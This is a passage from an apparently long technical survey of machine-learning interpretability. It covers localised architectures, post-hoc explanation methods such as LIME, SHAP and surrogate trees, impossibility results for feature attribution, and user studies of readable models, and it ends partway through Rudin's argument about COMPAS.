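Designers could restrict how a network's parts interact, instead of searching the finished network for readable regions. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, propose building machines whose nodes exchange less information but can each compute a more complex function. They argue that neural networks spread each concept over many neurons partly because modern chips make dense connections efficient. On hardware with slower connections, designers would have to keep related computation together, which should make it easier to see what each part does.

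Seet and colleagues offer an argument, not an experiment. They reason by analogy from decision trees and additive models, which sum a separate curve for each feature, and then survey hardware that might suit such a design. They use "localised" to mean that a function belongs to an identifiable part of the machine. A machine could have this property without tying each prediction to one cell of the input space. A node that computes a richer function may also be harder to understand, so some of the complexity could move inside the nodes. Seet and colleagues suggest a penalty on complicated interactions to prevent this, but acknowledge that their ideal version, a tree that can choose among many kinds of split, would be extremely inefficient to train.

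In one related experiment, Liu and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on long connections between neurons. The networks became more modular and easier to interpret, with only a slight loss of performance, but the tasks were small and the experiment used ordinary hardware.

### Where the effort to explain networks stands

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the inner workings of large networks, now focuses mostly on neurons, directions and the circuits that connect them, and seldom on regions of the input space. Its most ambitious aim has been to explain a network's whole computation in terms people can understand. Two leading teams have recently moved away from that aim. Google DeepMind's team turned to more immediate problems in 2025, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains. Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year, according to Lindsey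 (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been difficult to produce, but that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such translations, although the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Part of the reason for the change is urgency, since newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and people who read only the written reasoning may miss what led to an action. A translation is far shorter than a list of regions or circuits, but it lacks the explicit test that defines a tree's cell and shows the reader exactly which inputs a rule covers.

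Some researchers remain more optimistic about interpreting individual neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find that neurons in language models are sparse and predictable, and that short descriptions can capture what they do. They tested the descriptions partly by using them to predict when a neuron would be active. One neuron responds to Colorado and, in rare cases, to tornadoes.

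## Explaining a black box after training

Most post-hoc methods use a network's inputs and outputs, not its hidden regions or weights. An analyst runs the network on many inputs, records the outputs, and builds a simpler account of how the two are related. This works on any model the analyst can run. LIME and SHAP explain one prediction at a time, while a surrogate tree is meant to explain all of them.

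### A small model around one applicant

LIME (short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a small model to the black box near a single case. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, describe how it works on tables of data:

1. Draw many artificial cases at random, with the same averages and spreads as the real data.
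2. Run the black box on each one and record the probability it outputs.
3. Give each artificial case a weight that shrinks with its distance from the case to be explained.
4. Fit a linear formula to the weighted cases and report its coefficients.

A setting called the width controls how quickly the weights shrink. Its default is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features.

Suppose the lender's black box makes the same predictions as the three-cell loan tree, and an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.30 and no missed payment wants to know how much debt matters. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can vary only the debt ratio, spread the artificial cases evenly, count every case within a distance h equally and ignore the rest. The black box outputs 1 ("default") above 0.4 and 0 below. If the applicant is at a distance a from that border, the best-fitting line has

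slope = 3(h² − a²) / (4h³)

when h is greater than a, and a slope of 0 otherwise.

| Width h | Slope for debt ratio 0.30 | Slope for debt ratio 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 5.6 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

With a width of 0.1, debt seems irrelevant for the first applicant and very important for the second, although both are in cell C. With a width of 0.2, it seems important for both. Each slope correctly summarizes the black box over some range of debt ratios, but a reader who sees only the slope doesn't know which range.

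A cell has the same fixed borders for everyone in it. LIME centres a new neighbourhood on each applicant, and in the real method the neighbourhood fades out gradually instead of ending at a border. LIME can therefore show that the second applicant is close to a refusal, which the constant prediction in cell C doesn't show. But the path to C includes the condition "debt ratio at most 0.4", so a reader of the tree can work out exactly how close the applicant is.

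Laugel and colleagues found that LIME's neighbourhoods can be too wide to be local. They trained a random forest on two interlocking half-moons of points and used LIME to explain its predictions at three places. The border between the forest's two predicted classes ran in a different direction near each place, but the three lines LIME fitted had similar slopes. LIME draws its artificial cases from the whole range of the data, so a feature that matters everywhere can hide one that matters only near the case being explained.

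On a credit dataset, LIME's agreement with the black box in a small sphere around each case averaged 0.67, where 1 is perfect. Choosing a narrower width raised the average only to 0.70, but finding the black box's nearest border and drawing the artificial cases around it raised the average to 0.85. On three other real datasets, LIME scored between 0.64 and 0.86, and the border-based method scored between 0.79 and 0.98.

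### Sharing out a prediction among the features

SHAP starts from the average prediction and divides the difference between that average and one applicant's prediction among the features. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, describe the calculation as revealing the applicant's features one at a time. Let v(S) be the average output when the features in S are known. Then

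share of feature j = average over all orders of [v(features before j, plus j) − v(features before j)]

One applicant in cell B of the loan tree has a debt ratio of 0.3 and a missed payment. With "default" coded as 1 and "repay" as 0, v(S) is the tree's average prediction when all 1,000 applicants take this person's values for the features in S and keep their own values for the others.

| Known features | Average prediction | Who gets "default" |
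|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | The 500 people in A and B |
| Debt ratio of 0.3 | 0.2 | The 200 people with a missed payment |
| Missed payment | 1 | Everyone |
| Both | 1 | Everyone |

Two features can be added in two orders. If the missed payment comes first, it raises the average prediction from 0.5 to 1, and the debt ratio then adds nothing. If the debt ratio comes first, it lowers the average prediction from 0.5 to 0.2, and the missed payment then raises it by 0.8. Averaging over the two orders gives the missed payment a share of (0.5 + 0.8) / 2 = +0.65 and the debt ratio a share of (0 − 0.3) / 2 = −0.15. Added to the baseline of 0.5, these shares give the prediction of 1.

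The missed payment alone is the sufficient reason for this prediction. SHAP also gives debt a share, because low debt lowers the predicted risk of many other applicants. Someone who read −0.15 as "your low debt helped you" would be wrong about the decision, although the number correctly measures debt's share of the difference between this prediction and the average.

The answer also depends on the comparison group. Suppose the lender compares this person only with the 500 people in cell C, who the tree predicts will repay. The baseline is then 0, the missed payment gets +1 and the debt ratio gets 0. This comparison is probably closer to what a refused applicant wants to know.

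### Exact values for trees

SHAP gets harder to compute as the number of features grows. Twenty features have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, and grouping the orders that reveal the same features first still leaves about a million sets of features to average over. For most models, analysts estimate the shares from a random sample. For one kidney disease dataset, Lundberg and colleagues calculated that precise estimates would take almost two days of processor time, or more than three years if they included interactions between pairs of features.

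Shapley values are faster to compute for trees because a leaf's contribution to the average prediction depends only on the features tested on its path. A program can therefore go through the leaves and add up the results. Lundberg and colleagues used this to compute exact Shapley values in polynomial time, in an algorithm usually called TreeSHAP. A lender could then make decisions with a readable tree and still send each applicant a SHAP breakdown. TreeSHAP also works on ensembles, where showing an applicant the path through each of several hundred trees would not help.

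TreeSHAP's computation is exact, but the analyst still has to choose what to average. By default, when TreeSHAP reaches a test on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training cases in each. Among the 600 people with low debt, 100 have missed a payment, so v(debt ratio) is 0.167 instead of 0.2, and the shares for the applicant in B become +0.67 and −0.17. The other three-leaf tree makes the same predictions for everyone but tests for missed payments first, and the default setting gives +0.65 and −0.15 for it. An alternative setting treats the features as independent and gives +0.65 and −0.15 for both trees.

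An older method depends far more on the order of the tests, because it follows the path and credits each feature with the change in the prediction at its own test. It gives +0.83 and −0.33 on the tree that tests debt first, and +0.5 and 0 on the other. Lundberg and colleagues show that it systematically gives too little credit to features near the root, which averaging over all orders corrects.

### Fitting a tree to the whole black box

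Unlike LIME and SHAP, a surrogate tree gives a single explanation that covers all applicants. The algorithm that learns the tree can never run out of labelled cases, as an ordinary one can, because it can generate new applicants and label them with the black box's predictions.

*Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) describes TREPAN, an algorithm that extracts trees from neural networks. TREPAN considers at least 10,000 cases before it chooses any split, and generates most of them itself if necessary. It first models how the real data are distributed, so that the tree describes the network mainly where cases are likely to occur. It grows the tree at whichever node is expected to increase fidelity to the network the most. Each test can check whether at least m of n conditions hold, such as two out of three warning signs.

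Craven tested TREPAN on six classification tasks, chosen because neural networks did better on them than ordinary trees. All figures in the table are percentages on cases held back from training.

| Task | Fidelity to network | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes in bacterial DNA | 94.1 | 94.1 | 93.1 | 90.4 |
| Heart disease | 96.0 | 84.5 | 83.2 | 74.6 |
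| Stress in English words | 91.0 | 87.2 | 83.9 | 80.9 |
| Promoters in bacterial DNA | 89.1 | 90.6 | 87.4 | 85.0 |
| Telephone faults | 89.3 | 65.3 | 63.3 | 60.7 |
| Votes in Congress | 96.8 | 92.2 | 91.3 | 89.7 |

TREPAN's surrogate trees were less accurate than the network every time, but more accurate than C4.5 trees trained directly on the data. A black box can therefore help a program find a more accurate tree, but not always one that is easier to read. On the promoter data, TREPAN's trees had about 12 tests with a total of 106 features, while C4.5's had seven tests with one feature each.

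On a seventh task, predicting whether the dollar would rise or fall against the German mark, fidelity was only about 80 per cent. Many of the network's predictions were close to zero, so a tiny error in the tree could turn a predicted rise into a fall. Craven found that trading on the tree's predictions would have produced almost the same profits as trading on the network's, so most of the disagreements would have cost little.

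Later methods put linear formulas in the surrogate's leaves. In *Locally Interpretable Models and Effects based on Supervised Partitioning (LIME-SUP)*, Hu, Chen and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo (2018) fitted such surrogates, called model trees, to the outputs of boosted trees. They compared their box-shaped cells with an equal number of nearest-prototype cells, which k-means had placed without using the black box's output. The comparison used R², the share of the variation in that output that the surrogate reproduces.

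| Data | R² with a tree | R² with the best k-means version |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 6 features | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Loan defaults, about 37,000 records | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Mortgages, one million records | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The first comparison favors the tree because the simulated inputs contained no clusters for k-means to find. On the real loans, the tree missed a quarter of the variation. It used only 24 features, while the black box used more than 500, so some of the variation it missed may have depended on the other features. For the mortgages, both models used the same seven features, and eight cells were enough to reproduce nearly all of the variation.

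GLEAMS (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024) spreads its artificial cases evenly over the whole input space. It keeps splitting the space into cells until a linear formula reproduces at least 95 per cent of the variation in a cell or too few cases remain. After that, an explanation requires no further runs of the black box, whereas LIME generates 5,000 new cases for every query. Visani and colleagues also point out that, unlike LIME's users, GLEAMS's users know exactly where each formula applies.

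Covering the feature space evenly becomes impractical with many features, and GLEAMS did worse on a model that had more of them. Visani and colleagues checked whether the features with the largest coefficients in a cell were also the ones that changed the prediction most there. For a neural network that predicted wine quality, GLEAMS had a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.51 for LIME and 0.53 for SHAP. For one that predicted house prices from more features, GLEAMS had a correlation of −0.19, compared with 0.63 for LIME and 0.82 for SHAP. Visani and colleagues report fidelity only for two artificial models made of box-shaped cells, which GLEAMS recovered almost perfectly.

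### Changing the black box, or replacing it

In TREPAN, LIME-SUP and GLEAMS, the tree only describes the black box, which still makes the predictions. If no small tree describes it well, the analyst has little choice but to accept a larger tree or a worse description. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) therefore trains the network itself to be easier to describe. Experts first divide the inputs into familiar groups, such as intensive-care patients with different levels of illness. During training, the program repeatedly fits a tree to the network's outputs in each group and penalises the network if the average path through the tree is long.

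Wu and colleagues found that penalising total complexity over all groups made the network too simple in easy groups and left it complicated in hard ones. They therefore penalise only the few most complicated groups at any time. On an artificial dataset with noisy labels, this shortened the average path through the trees from 18 tests to 8. It also raised accuracy from 83 to 93 per cent, because the penalty discouraged overfitting. The network still makes every prediction, and on six real datasets the trees agreed with it in 88 to 91 per cent of cases.

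*SynthTree* (Kuriabov and Li, 2024) uses a black box only to train a tree that then replaces it. The method divides the data into many small clusters, creates 100 artificial cases in each, and labels them with the black box's predictions. It fits a linear formula to every cluster and grows a tree that puts clusters with similar formulas in the same leaf. It then fits one formula per leaf, using both real and artificial cases. A person affected by a decision can read the tree that produced it, so the tree's fidelity to the black box no longer matters to them.

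A model that replaces a black box should be judged by how much accuracy it loses. Kuriabov and Li measured AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random case with the outcome than to one without it. Guessing scores 0.5. On the COMPAS rearrest data, SynthTree scored 0.743 with 16 leaves, while four black boxes scored between 0.697 and 0.843. CART scored 0.680 with 3,249 leaves, but that is about one leaf for every five people in the dataset, so the researchers can't have pruned it much. On a marketing dataset, SynthTree scored 0.891, almost matching the best black box's 0.894. On Californian house prices, its typical error was 44 per cent larger than the best black box's and only slightly smaller than CART's.

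### What a fidelity figure can hide

Suppose the lender's network makes the same predictions as the three-cell loan tree, and an analyst describes the network with a surrogate that tests only the debt ratio. The surrogate and the network agree about everyone in A and C, so the surrogate's fidelity is 90 per cent, as good as most of the figures above. But it is wrong about all 100 people in B, giving them the description "low debt, therefore repay" when the network turned them down for a missed payment.

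Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, note that analysts measure fidelity with the same scores as accuracy. Fidelity figures therefore have the same weakness as overall accuracy, and the analyst can address it in the same way, by reporting fidelity separately for each leaf of the surrogate and then looking for a split that isolates the disagreements. Here, fidelity would be 100 per cent for the high-debt leaf and 83 per cent for the other.

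How well an explanation agrees with the black box also depends on the size of the region where agreement is measured. Laugel and colleagues found that LIME agreed with the random forest better over large regions than immediately around the case it was meant to explain. A single figure for the whole dataset would not have shown this difference.

Wu and colleagues don't consider perfect fidelity desirable, because a network that always agreed with a small tree would have no advantage over it. That makes sense if the aim is to predict well and learn roughly how the network behaves. Imperfect fidelity is less satisfactory for an applicant who wants to know why the lender refused a particular loan, because the tree may misrepresent the network's decision in that case. Rudin similarly objects that such explanations must sometimes be wrong.

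### When explanations disagree

For the applicant in B, SHAP gives the debt ratio a share of −0.15. A version of LIME that varied only the debt ratio would give it a coefficient of 0, because the prediction is "default" at every debt ratio. An analyst who ran both would have to decide whether debt mattered.

Explanation methods often conflict in practice. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84 per cent of the data scientists had come across conflicting explanations in their daily work. The researchers call for measures that would show which explanation to trust. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different methods agree about it more often. This makes the analyst's work easier, but methods that agree can still all be misleading.

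Explanations can also differ between two runs on the same applicant, because LIME and most methods of estimating SHAP values draw artificial cases at random. Drawing more samples reduces this variation, and TreeSHAP avoids it. People can also manipulate explanations, so an auditor should be careful with those supplied by an interested party.

More samples don't help when the instability comes from the data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a short, computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. If the lender records both the debt ratio and a bank's debt score, which rise and fall together, one accurate model may rely mainly on the ratio and another, trained on the same records, mainly on the score. A faithful ranking puts the ratio first for one model and the score first for the other, but a stable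 ranking has to be the same for both. Leaving the two features unordered would avoid this conflict, but a complete ranking has to put one above the other.

The analyst can avoid this problem by giving up completeness and reporting that the two features are tied. Switching to readable models would not solve it, because the proof requires only a Rashomon set (a set of models that perform about equally well) whose members disagree about which feature matters more, and sparse trees often have such a set.

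### Feature shares and the effect of a change

A positive share does not show that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a share of zero does not show that the feature makes no difference, though people often read shares in these ways. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that neither inference is valid for a class of methods that includes SHAP. Every method in the class is complete, which here means that the shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. Every method is also linear, meaning that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's share depends only on that feature's function.

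Suppose two models predict risk from the debt ratio alone. Both give a risk of 0.6 at a ratio of 0.3, and both average 0.5 over all applicants. In one, the risk rises as the ratio passes 0.3, and in the other it falls. Completeness alone requires the ratio's share to be 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 in both models, so an applicant can't tell from the share whether to raise or lower the ratio.

The general proof uses the same method. A sufficiently flexible model can combine any behaviour near the applicant with any share for the feature, because its predictions for people far away can be adjusted until the average gives that share. Someone might use the shares to decide whether a model's output rises or falls with a feature. If their rule is right with probability at least s for every model whose output rises, then it is right with probability at most 1 − s for some model whose output falls. The rule's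 worst-case accuracy is therefore no better than a coin toss.

The theorem requires some comparison cases outside the neighbourhood of interest and a class of models that can take any piecewise linear shape inside it. Large enough ReLU networks qualify. The shares do reveal the direction of each effect for linear models, which don't meet the second condition. The theorem describes the worst case, so networks trained on real data might have been easier to explain.

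Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and picked 20 test cases. For each case, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10 per cent of its range and recorded the network's output. They checked whether explanations could predict both whether the output would be higher after an increase or a decrease and whether the network was unusually sensitive to the feature.

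SHAP and Integrated Gradients, both complete and linear methods, did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Integrated Gradients adds up the network's slopes along a line from a reference input to the case being explained. LIME and simple slopes were sometimes much better on tabular data, presumably because both questions were about small changes. On images, every method was close to guessing.

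Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then putting it to the model directly. To learn whether a feature matters near an applicant, change it at random several times and see whether the output moves. Suppose the feature can change by up to δ, the smallest change in output worth detecting is ε, and the output never changes more than L times as fast as the input. Then n trials detect a sensitive model with probability at least

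1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials are enough for 92 per cent. If ten features can change together, the curse of dimensionality raises the number of trials to roughly 20,000. With a small tree, a reader can look up the neighbouring cells instead of sampling.

### Why people still explain black boxes

One defence of post-hoc methods is that black boxes are already in use. A hospital that has bought a model, or a regulator examining one, may be able to run it but not replace it. Lundberg and colleagues used SHAP values to monitor a model in a hospital and identify which features were making its performance worse over time. A rough explanation can also be enough to expose a serious mistake. Guidotti and colleagues describe an image classifier that recognised wolves by the snow in the background. An explanation that highlighted the snow would be useful even if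 its numbers were imprecise, because the developers could confirm the problem by testing pictures of huskies in snow.

Defenders can also reply that SHAP compares a case with an average, so nobody should expect it to predict the effect of a small change. It can be poor at that and still be good at showing which features a model uses. Visani and colleagues trained models that could use only some of the available features, then checked how many of those features SHAP and LIME ranked at the top. For boosted trees on three datasets, SHAP found 97 to 100 per cent of them and LIME 85 to 89 per cent. For neural networks, SHAP found 69 to 87 per cent and LIME 74 to 80 per cent.

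That reply makes whoever supplies the explanation responsible for clarifying it. The lender would have to say which comparison a SHAP share represents, and most applicants would probably still take the share as advice. For applicants who want to know what to change, a counterfactual that the lender has tested on the black box is a direct answer.

Tests of explanations could also be better. Lundberg and colleagues compared explanation methods on 21 measures, using three types of model and three datasets, and TreeSHAP performed best overall. But they designed the measures themselves, and none of the measures can show whether an explanation answers a user's particular question. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* takes a more modest approach, treating explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of checking a model.

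Some of this checking is easy with a surrogate tree. The lender can run the tree and the network on the same applicant and discard the tree's explanation if their predictions differ. If they agree, the lender can keep the conditions on the path fixed, vary the other features many times, and see whether the network's prediction stays the same. For an applicant in C, the explanation from the surrogate that tests only the debt ratio would pass the first check, since both models predict "repay". It would fail the second because adding a missed payment would change the network's prediction.

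## Whether people understand trees better

A loan officer could try to use the three-cell loan tree to work out what it will predict for an applicant, which researchers call simulation, or to answer a "what if" question, such as whether the prediction would change without the missed payment. The officer could also try to notice when a prediction is probably wrong, perhaps because an applicant in cell A has large savings, or use the tree to make better lending decisions.

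Being good at one of these doesn't guarantee being good at the others. An officer who can simulate the tree perfectly and always follows it makes the same 205 errors as the tree. To make fewer, the officer has to know when to overrule the tree, and its rules don't contain that information. Experiments with trees have mostly tested simulation and "what if" questions, while the larger experiments on decisions have used other kinds of model.

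### Running a model by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues compared decision trees, logistic regression and neural networks in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019). They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had tried to answer correctly. Each person ran one model of each type by hand on a given input, then said what the model would predict if one feature changed slightly. All the questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

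The models were small. The artificial data had two to five features, and the neural network had one hidden layer of three units. Participants saw the tree as a diagram and the other two models as worksheets with a blank for each step of the arithmetic. For the "what if" question, they could see their earlier work but had no blanks for redoing it.

| Model | Simulation correct | "What if" correct | Both correct |
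|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People did significantly better with trees than with logistic regression or neural networks on both questions, even after a correction for the number of tests. On the "what if" question, their results with neural networks were indistinguishable from guessing. They did better with logistic regression than with neural networks on that question, but not significantly better on simulation. Slack and colleagues caution that the lack of a significant difference may be because the two worksheets looked very similar.

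Presentation could also explain part of the trees' lead. A person can understand a formula and still make a mistake multiplying decimals, and the tree diagram required no multiplication. The experiment is good evidence that people follow a small tree diagram more reliably than a page of arithmetic, but weaker evidence about how much of the difference comes from the type of model.

Slack and colleagues also counted the elementary operations needed for each prediction. In one of their trees, a path with five tests takes 17 operations and a path with ten takes 32. People's accuracy on trees fell as the count rose. They consistently failed on the largest neural networks, which took more than 100 operations, and some spent over half an hour on a network. A path through a tree would need about 33 tests to reach 100 operations. Nobody in the study was given a path that long, so we can't tell whether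 people failed because of the number of operations or the type of model.

### Which trees are easier to read

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, tested trees with three to 11 leaves on a group of 69 data-mining experts, other IT specialists and students, 52 of whom completed all 98 questions. The trees sorted animals into classes such as birds and fish. People classified an animal correctly 98 per cent of the time. They were right 88 per cent of the time when asked which features would need to change to put the animal in another class. Finding an unusual feature within a class, such as a bird's inability to fly, meant looking over much of the tree, and only 73 per cent of those answers were right.

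The depth of the leaf that a question concerned mattered most. Questions about deeper leaves took longer and felt harder, while the total number of leaves had a weaker effect. This makes sense because someone whose case reaches a leaf after one test can ignore the rest of the tree. But when people rated whole trees, their ratings correlated more strongly with the number of leaves (0.97 across 11 trees) than with the depth of the tree (0.57).

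Studies disagree about whether depth matters when the number of leaves is fixed. Piltaver and colleagues showed people two trees with nine leaves each, one twice as deep as the other. About a third saw no difference, and those with a clear preference were split roughly evenly. In *Measuring Interpretability for Different Types of Machine Learning Models*, Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2018) fitted a regression to questionnaire answers. According to Babbar and colleagues, the regression showed that trees with fewer leaves were more interpretable, and that among trees with equally few leaves, deep ones were more interpretable than shallow ones.

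A deeper tree can have shorter paths for most cases. In a balanced tree with eight leaves, every case goes through three tests. If the eight leaves instead hang off a chain of seven tests, and half the remaining cases leave at each test, the average case goes through only about two. Piltaver and colleagues therefore recommend putting the most common cases near the top. The two best loan trees make identical predictions, but the one that starts with the debt ratio needs 1.6 tests per applicant on average, and the one that starts with missed payments needs 1.8. The evidence for deep trees is still limited, since Zhou and colleagues measured opinions and Piltaver and colleagues compared only one pair of deeper and shallower trees.

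How a tree is drawn can matter as much as its size. On a scale from −3 to 3, people preferred a coloured diagram to indented text by an average of 2.3, and a tree with four leaves to one with ten by an average of 1.9. *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, a 2023 workshop paper, builds a model of the user's comprehension into the training of the tree. It reports that this significantly improved both understanding and classification on data about Crohn's disease.

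A diagram may not be the best way to present a partition. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, asked business students to classify cases, check statements against a model and judge whether two models were equivalent. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the results favoured decision tables in which exactly one row applies to each case. Each row of such a table is a cell of a partition, so a lender could print the loan tree as a three-row table. The students had never used any of the formats, however, and people who regularly work with tree diagrams might do better with them. In an earlier survey by Allahyari and Lavesson, 50 students found trees more understandable than rules, but the survey collected only opinions.

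### Noticing a model's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online workers in all predicted New York apartment prices with the help of a linear formula. The formula used either two features or eight, and only some participants could see it. In the main comparisons, everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions from the formula.

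As expected, people were best at simulating the visible formula with two features. But they followed its predictions no more closely than those of the hidden formula with eight, even though in the first experiment they said they were slightly more confident in the visible one. Following either formula more closely would have made their own estimates more accurate.

Seeing the formula also made people worse at correcting a large mistake. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it valued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

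In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. It returned in the fourth, except among participants who saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment. They suggest asking users for their own judgement first, warning them about unusual cases, and hiding the model's workings until someone asks for them.

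They point out that trees might give different results. A path through a tree contains no coefficients, so it may be less distracting. But a formula with two features is hardly more complicated than the path to cell B, and it still caused the problem.

Trees make some warnings easy to produce. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study in which 25 people formed a more accurate picture of an AI system when its errors were less random and its decision boundary was simpler. This suggests that people might learn when to distrust a tree more easily if its errors are concentrated in one cell than if they are scattered. The lender could tell loan officers to check applicants in cell A carefully, since most of the tree's errors are there. That warning would not help with an applicant in C who has just lost a job, because C looks safe.

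In the apartment experiments, the researchers chose the apartments with too many bathrooms because they had read the model's formula and could see where it would fail. They say this would have been harder with a black box. A readable model may therefore help someone looking for faults, even if it doesn't help people judging one case after another.

### Deciding with a model's help

A direct test of whether readable models improve decisions would give one group of loan officers a decision tree and another an equally accurate neural network with SHAP explanations. A third group would get only the network's predictions, and a fourth would get no model. Researchers would then compare the number of errors each group made. Each of the recent studies described here covers only part of this comparison.

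*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested an inherently interpretable model, though not a tree. The model predicted hourly bicycle rentals by adding up the values of six curves, one for each feature. About half of the 280 online participants saw the curves. All participants could earn a bonus for accurate predictions, and some had to decide beforehand whether to rely on the model.

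People who saw the curves were slightly more likely to choose the model and made slightly smaller errors, but neither difference was statistically significant. Allowing people to adjust the predictions clearly made them more willing to use the model. The study was too small to rule out an effect of transparency, because only 180 people faced the choice, and groups of that size reliably reveal only differences of about 20 percentage points or more.

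For post-hoc explanations, the most realistic evidence comes from fraud detection. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. The reviewers saw a model's score either alone or with one of eight versions of Shapley values and decided whether each case was risky. No version reliably improved their accuracy, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by roughly 50 to 60 per cent.

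Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could encourage people to rely too much on a model. Greater confidence doesn't prove that people relied on it too much, and the accuracy estimates are too imprecise to rule out moderate gains or losses from any one version. The study also found that explanations concentrated on a few features did not make people more confident or seem clearer to them. This contradicts a common assumption about short explanations, although a short list of feature shares is not the same as a small model.

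Explanations sometimes improve decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments with text. In one, people had to spot deceptive writing, and all three types of explanation reliably improved their accuracy. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and the explanations could add almost nothing to what they already knew. The paper proposes estimating how much explanations could help before running a study. By that reasoning, a path through the loan tree would help an experienced officer only if it drew attention to something the officer would otherwise miss or misjudge.

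The form of an explanation can matter too. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactuals that give a single value against ones that give a range. Compared with no explanation, only the ranges significantly improved people's understanding of the model and their trust, as shown by their choices. This is mildly encouraging for trees, whose cells already consist of ranges. An applicant with no missed payments learns more from "any debt ratio up to 0.4" than from "a debt ratio of 0.39". However, *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compared pictures, rules and ordinary language in a randomised online experiment and found that explanations mattered but their format did not.

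### Experts and larger models

In experiments, online workers and students usually see a model for the first time and use it for less than an hour. The participants in the bicycle study, for example, finished in about 20 minutes. A loan officer might use the same tree every day for a year, memorise it, and learn from experience which predictions to doubt. Short experiments can't measure this learning, and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues acknowledge this limit even for their fraud study.

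Experience with trees helps most on the harder questions. When Piltaver and colleagues asked which features would have to change, data-mining experts answered 96 per cent correctly and students 83 per cent. When the task was to find unusual features, experts answered 89 per cent correctly and students 64 per cent. In the fraud study, professional analysts, who had experience in the field of application, were about 12 per cent faster on a typical case than the other participants, but not detectably more accurate.

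Specialists may also like a transparent system even if it doesn't speed up their work. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) studied software that helps people find brief disturbances in sleep recordings. Participants rated their confidence at 9.1 on average with the transparent version and 7.8 with the black box, and they found the transparent version's predictions easier to check. One participant worked 1.5 times as fast with the transparent version when its help was available from the start, but took about twice as long when using it for quality control.

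These experiments also don't show how well people cope with large trees. Piltaver and colleagues tested trees with at most 11 leaves, and people rated none of them as difficult on average. Recent studies have often kept the task simple too. *ReShap* (2026) asked 50 people to work out which move a decision tree would make in the video game Ms. Pac-Man and to say how much they trusted it. The researchers tested only one game and one model to spare the participants effort, so the study can show whether people can follow that tree, but not whether they would understand it better than another kind of model.

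## The argument for using interpretable models instead

User studies have not yet shown that readable models lead to better decisions. Rudin's argument for them mostly rests on something else, namely whether the reasons people receive for a decision are the real ones. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. For a high-stakes decision, people need to know how the model actually reached its prediction.
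2. A post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to a black box. If it were, it could replace the black box.
3. When the data are structured and the features are meaningful, an interpretable model usually predicts about as well as a black box.
4. People should therefore use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

Structured data here means tables of recorded facts, like the lender's, as opposed to images or text.

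### Do people need the real reasons?

The main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts were using for bail and parole decisions when Rudin wrote. It estimates how likely a person is to be arrested after release, and its formula is secret. COMPAS ignores how serious the current charge is, so judges have to account for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. If the formula were published, judges could see what it leaves out.

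COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs. If each has a 1 per cent chance of containing a typing error, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ = 0.73

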